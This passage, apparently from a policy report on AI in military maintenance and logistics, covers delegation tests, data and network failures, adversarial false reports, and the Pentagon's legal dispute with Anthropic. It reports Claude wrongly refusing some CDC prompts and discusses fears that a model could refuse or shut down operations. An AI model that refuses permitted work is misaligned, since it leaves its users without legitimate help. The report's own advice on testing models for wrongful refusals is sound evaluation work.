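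British policy puts more stress on naming who is responsible. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI policy requires clear human responsibility for AI-enabled systems, and its 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. NATO's AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, also commits members to human responsibility and accountability. These documents apply to spare-parts forecasts as well as targeting systems, but they don't specify how many correct predictions justify a longer maintenance interval.

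All these policies keep people accountable, but that works only if each person answers for something they could have checked. The engineer who approves a credit should answer for the evidence behind it, the mechanic for doing the work properly, and the commander for the decision to fly. A mechanic who follows an approved credit shouldn't be blamed if the approval was wrong.

### Should armed forces delegate faster?

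The first argument for moving quickly is that delay wastes mechanics' time. Suppose a longer maintenance interval for a bearing would save 40 hours of work per helicopter each year. In a fleet of 500, each year of delay would waste 20,000 hours, about a year's work for ten mechanics. Unnecessary maintenance can also do harm, because a mechanic may damage a sound gearbox by opening it. The old interval may also never have met the standard of proof that engineers now demand of the new one. The wait can be very long. Twenty years after the Pentagon first endorsed predictive maintenance, no service was using it routinely.

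The argument for caution is that wrongly lengthening a maintenance interval can do more harm than wrongly keeping it. If those 500 helicopters each fly 200 hours a year, the fleet flies 100,000 hours a year. In the earlier example, doubling the interval without effective monitoring would raise bearing failures from about one every five years to about four. If each failure can kill a crew, saving 20,000 hours of mechanics' time does not justify the added risk. The monitoring might not work, since the software on the destroyer USS *Mason* gave wrong prompts in its first trial.

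We think caution is right for the bearing, but it doesn't justify waiting indefinitely. A service can keep the interval while the software runs in the background, as long as it sets a date by which engineers must approve the change, reject it or state what evidence is missing. A deadline would address the best argument for speed, which is that trials can go on for years without anyone having to decide. It would also be unreasonable to apply the bearing's standard to everything, because most maintenance decisions can't kill anyone. Software could take over many of those decisions much sooner.

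### A test for delegation

The cases above suggest that a service needs more proof before relying on software when an error would do more harm or the decision would be harder to reverse. Whether it has that proof depends on the software's track record and on whether anyone can check the decision independently.

| Decision | If the software is wrong | Can people reverse it? | Evidence available | Reasonable role for software |
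|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order a cheap seal early | A spare sits on a shelf | Yes | Later orders, within months | Act unless stopped |
| Add an inspection | A mechanic loses some time | Yes | The inspection itself | Recommend, on modest evidence |
| Postpone replacing a gearbox bearing | The crew may die | Only before it fails | Tests on known faults, and removed bearings | Replace the interval only with a credit, extended in steps |
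| Change a readiness rating | Help goes to the wrong unit | Usually, in the next report | Outside inspections | Prompt an inspection |
| Cut a wartime stock of interceptors | The country runs short in a war | Only over years | Some data on use, but no test of the whole plan | Inform the decision |

A track record is evidence only about the type of decision it covers. Software that orders seals well may not order bearings well, and a model that has often been right about adding inspections may not be able to tell when one can safely be removed. Decisions where a mistake does little harm are still a good place to start, because a service can collect hundreds of results from them without risking an aircraft.

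People can easily overestimate how independent two checks are. If each misses 10 percent of faults for unrelated reasons, together they will miss only 1 percent. But if both rely on the same faulty sensor, they may miss the same 10 percent, in which case the second adds nothing. A readiness model that uses a unit's own records is a poor check on that unit, much worse than a mechanic who opens the gearbox.

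The same test can apply when people want to overrule the software. A commander who flies an F-35 with a missing part record risks an irreversible accident, and the squadron may not have tracked how often such decisions were right. A mechanic's inspection can independently confirm that the part is fitted properly, but not how many hours it has left. The commander would have good grounds to fly if the depot or the manufacturer could confirm the remaining hours from its own paperwork. Without that confirmation, a missing record for a part with a strict life limit is a good reason to ground the aircraft in peacetime, even if the mechanics are sure they fitted the part correctly.

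## What happens when the data, the network or the supplier fails?

Software can keep giving confident advice after its data have gone wrong, because it often has no way to detect the error. A unit that loses its connection or its supplier knows about the loss, but may no longer have enough people to do the work by hand. Auditors and researchers have documented the problems with records and connections well, but there is much less public evidence on enemy interference. The clearest case of a supplier problem, the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, was still in court in November 2026.

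### Rounded hours and missing facts

When pilots round up their flying hours, maintenance falls due early and the data used to train forecasting software is distorted. Suppose a pump lasts 1,000 hours on average, but pilots log 5 percent more hours than they fly. The records will show an average life of 1,050 hours. This does little harm while every figure contains the same error. But if the service then fits automatic recorders, the software will receive true hours and still predict an average life of 1,050 hours, so its forecasts will be 50 hours late.

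Correcting the records can therefore make the forecasts worse for a while. A service can avoid this by storing the logged and recorded hours separately and retraining the software on the recorded hours before mechanics rely on it.

Missing facts can do as much harm as wrong ones. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a target that requires four long-range missiles. The software finds a squadron with two available F-35s, each able to carry two of the missiles, and two available pilots. However, pilots need a specific qualification to use this missile, and the squadron may keep its qualification records in its own files. Unless someone asks the squadron, the software can't determine whether the plan will work.

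If the software treats a blank as "qualified", larger plans are more likely to include an unqualified pilot. Suppose 95 percent of pilots have the qualification. If a plan uses 40 pilots chosen without regard to it, the chance that all 40 are qualified is only about 13 percent (0.95^40). As with a missing ammunition report, the software should treat the blank as unknown and keep the mission unconfirmed until somebody checks.

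The Pentagon has long known that its data is scattered. A major defence review called for common data standards twenty years ago. Since then, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the services have become much better at sharing intelligence and the positions of their units, but have made little progress in sharing data such as which trucks, drivers and repair parts are available. Some units withhold data because they fear that others will misread it or find mistakes in it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider these concerns reasonable, but want the units to help connect the data instead.

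Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum orders the services to keep catalogues of their data. A developer can learn from a catalogue that a squadron's spreadsheet exists, but somebody still has to check that the spreadsheet is right.

### A ship with a slow connection

Navy officials told GAO that ships have limited bandwidth for sending sensor data ashore, where analysts study the data and send back their findings. The Navy also now takes some readings every second instead of every hour, which produces 3,600 times as much data.

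Suppose a ship has 1,000 sensors, each reading is eight bytes, and the ship can spare 100 kilobits a second for maintenance data. It can send a day's hourly readings in about 15 seconds. If the sensors take a reading every second, sending a day's data takes more than 15 hours, and a backlog will grow if the connection is down for much of the day.

The ship can avoid most of this by analysing the readings on board. It could send each sensor's hourly average and maximum, and add the full record only when something looks abnormal. The maximum matters because an average can hide a brief spike in temperature or pressure. One sensor's full record for an hour would take about two seconds to send.

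Anything the crew might need before the connection returns has to be stored or run on the ship. This includes repair manuals, the maintenance schedule, the list of parts on board and alerts about dangerous faults. Retraining the model and comparing one ship's engines with those in the rest of the fleet can wait.

Units on land can also have trouble moving their data. Army officials told GAO that they had too few portable computers for copying data from vehicles and aircraft. They also had no replacement for some obsolete memory cards, which may limit how much the aircraft's sensors can record.

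If the monitoring fails, a crew can usually go back to fixed maintenance intervals. This works only if someone has kept recording running hours and the date of each job, even when the sensors seemed to make those records unnecessary.

Going back to the old interval is harder once a maintenance credit has extended it. Suppose engineers have extended a helicopter bearing's interval from 500 to 1,000 hours, and the vibration sensor fails at 700. Under the old rule, the bearing is 200 hours overdue. Grounding every such helicopter at once could stop a unit from operating, but flying on without the sensor removes the protection that justified the extension.

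The credit should therefore specify what crews must do when the sensor fails. In the earlier bearing example, a damaged bearing lasted at least 80 hours after the damage became detectable, and the rules let it run for at most 30 of those hours. A crew whose sensor fails could keep the same margin by inspecting the bearing within 30 hours of the last clean download. If no hand inspection can reliably find the damage, mechanics would have to replace the bearing within those 30 hours.

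Headquarters face a similar problem with staffing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that fast software may lead commanders to underestimate the people and time that difficult judgements need, which would leave the force less able to cope when the software fails. If 20 people with software really do the work of 2,000, they can do only about 1 percent of that work without it. A headquarters could decide in advance which tasks those 20 people would do, and practise them with the network switched off.

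### False reports and predictable routes

An enemy can do more damage than a random fault because it can choose the error. General Randall Reed heads US Transportation Command, which moves American forces and supplies around the world. In September 2026, he warned that adversaries could use AI to manipulate algorithms, which might lead military logisticians to make "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence" (Lawrence, 2026, *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*).

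Reed gave no example of such an attack. There appears to be no confirmed public case of an enemy corrupting a military supply model, although a force that discovered one would have good reason to keep it secret. The warning is still plausible because planning software depends on reports from many places and usually acts on them quickly.

Software that sends fuel wherever reports show the greatest shortage will send it to the wrong place if the reports are false. Even if the software handled 98 percent of ordinary reports correctly in testing, an enemy would try to falsify the few that matter most. Displaying the software's confidence may not help. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that AI tools can report wrong classifications with high confidence.

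A better defence is to compare each important report with evidence that an enemy would have to falsify separately. For example, if a unit claims to have used all its fuel, its vehicles' mileage should match. If a report would redirect more than a tenth of the day's fuel, the software could hold it until a person has contacted the unit. Checking 50 such reports a day, at five minutes each, would take about four hours of staff time. The checks would also delay some real emergency deliveries, so the threshold shouldn't be too low.

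Reed was also concerned about predictability. Supply systems built for peacetime efficiency rely on regular processes and precisely timed deliveries, which an enemy can study. Reed called this a "self-induced vulnerability" and said AI could help by randomising routes.

Suppose a convoy can reach a base by three roads, which take five, six and seven hours. An optimiser set only to minimise travel time will choose the five-hour road every day. An enemy who can block one road will soon learn which one to block. If the planner chooses at random, with an equal chance for each road, the average journey takes six hours, but the enemy blocks the convoy's road only one day in three.

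The extra hour is probably worthwhile on a dangerous route but not on a safe one. Randomising also does little good if all three roads cross the same bridge. Unless the software marks the seven-hour road as a deliberate choice, staff may switch back to a faster one.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

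Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic also believed that existing law did not address the surveillance AI had made possible. Hegseth replied that the Pentagon had other suppliers and that they would never hold a veto over it.

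On 27 February 2026, after the talks failed to produce an agreement, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. This label lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems.

The Pentagon argued that it couldn't rely on a supplier that might interfere with its operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to either restriction.

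Anthropic replied that the restrictions were only terms in a contract, which it had no technical means to enforce. It said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company sued in two courts, because the two laws send challenges to different places:

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
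|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on Pentagon technology purchases | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Did the government unlawfully retaliate against Anthropic? | Yes | No |
| Result | Struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

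The rulings conflict over retaliation, but both can be in force because they concern designations under different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier, but found that it had gone much further to punish the company for publicly criticising the government. As evidence, Lin cited an email, sent the day after the designation, in which Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

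The appeals court gave more weight to the military's judgement. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail.

The appeals judges disagreed mainly over whether a supplier needs hostile intent to be a supply-chain risk. The 2018 law covers suppliers that might "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority decided that the supplier's motive doesn't matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She wrote that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable would count as a risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a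 similar criticism. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. Unless the court overturns the ruling, the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude.

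### An adviser that somebody else built

In the San Francisco case, Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it. The model doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. To change it, Anthropic has to supply a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. Remote shutdown would be a more realistic danger if a force used a model running on the supplier's own computers.

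A deployed model may refuse a request because of how its maker trained it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude was refusing some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

A military user can test a model for wrongful refusals before relying on it. If the model wrongly refuses one request in 1,000, a test with 3,000 realistic requests has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one refusal. The requests should resemble wartime work, because a model that answers questions about truck repairs may refuse one about ammunition.

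The force may also lose a model because its own government decides to stop using it. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its organisations to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days. The dispute was over restrictions on two uses that had nothing to do with maintenance, but the order would also have applied to a Claude-based assistant that helped mechanics repair generators.

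A unit can prepare to replace its model by keeping its manuals, records and instructions in a form that another model can use. It should also keep several hundred past questions with known answers to test any replacement. A new model might be right 95 percent of the time, as the old one was, but get different questions wrong. Mechanics who had learned when to distrust the old model would have to learn when to distrust the new one.

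Switching AI models doesn't help if a contractor controls the maintenance data, as happened when the Air Force bought the C-130J without access to its detailed fault data. A service should secure the right to read an aircraft's fault data and use them in other companies' software before it chooses the aircraft, while manufacturers are still competing for the sale and it has the most bargaining power.

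### How manual staff work fails

Manual planning has serious weaknesses too. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list mistakes that commanders have made despite large staffs and rigorous procedures, including NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

Shared software should reduce copying errors in particular. If staff retype a stock figure five times on its way to headquarters, with a 1 percent chance of a mistake each time, the final figure will be wrong about 5 percent of the time. Entering it once into a shared system would reduce that to 1 percent.

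However, errors in a shared system can be harder to notice. When two offices keep separate spreadsheets, a disagreement between them prompts somebody to check, but there is no disagreement if both read the same wrong figure from a shared database. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that officers will check less themselves if they believe the software has already cross-checked everything. They also point out that armed forces understand the flaws of their existing methods fairly well, while some of the ways AI can fail are still unknown.

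A headquarters could use a little of the time it saves to check the data by hand. Suppose 5 percent of the entries in a supply database are wrong. An officer who picks 20 at random each day and phones the units to check them has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one error on the first day and about a 95 percent chance within three days. Someone at the unit would have to count the shells or look at the truck, because a clerk who reads the answer from the same database will only repeat the error.
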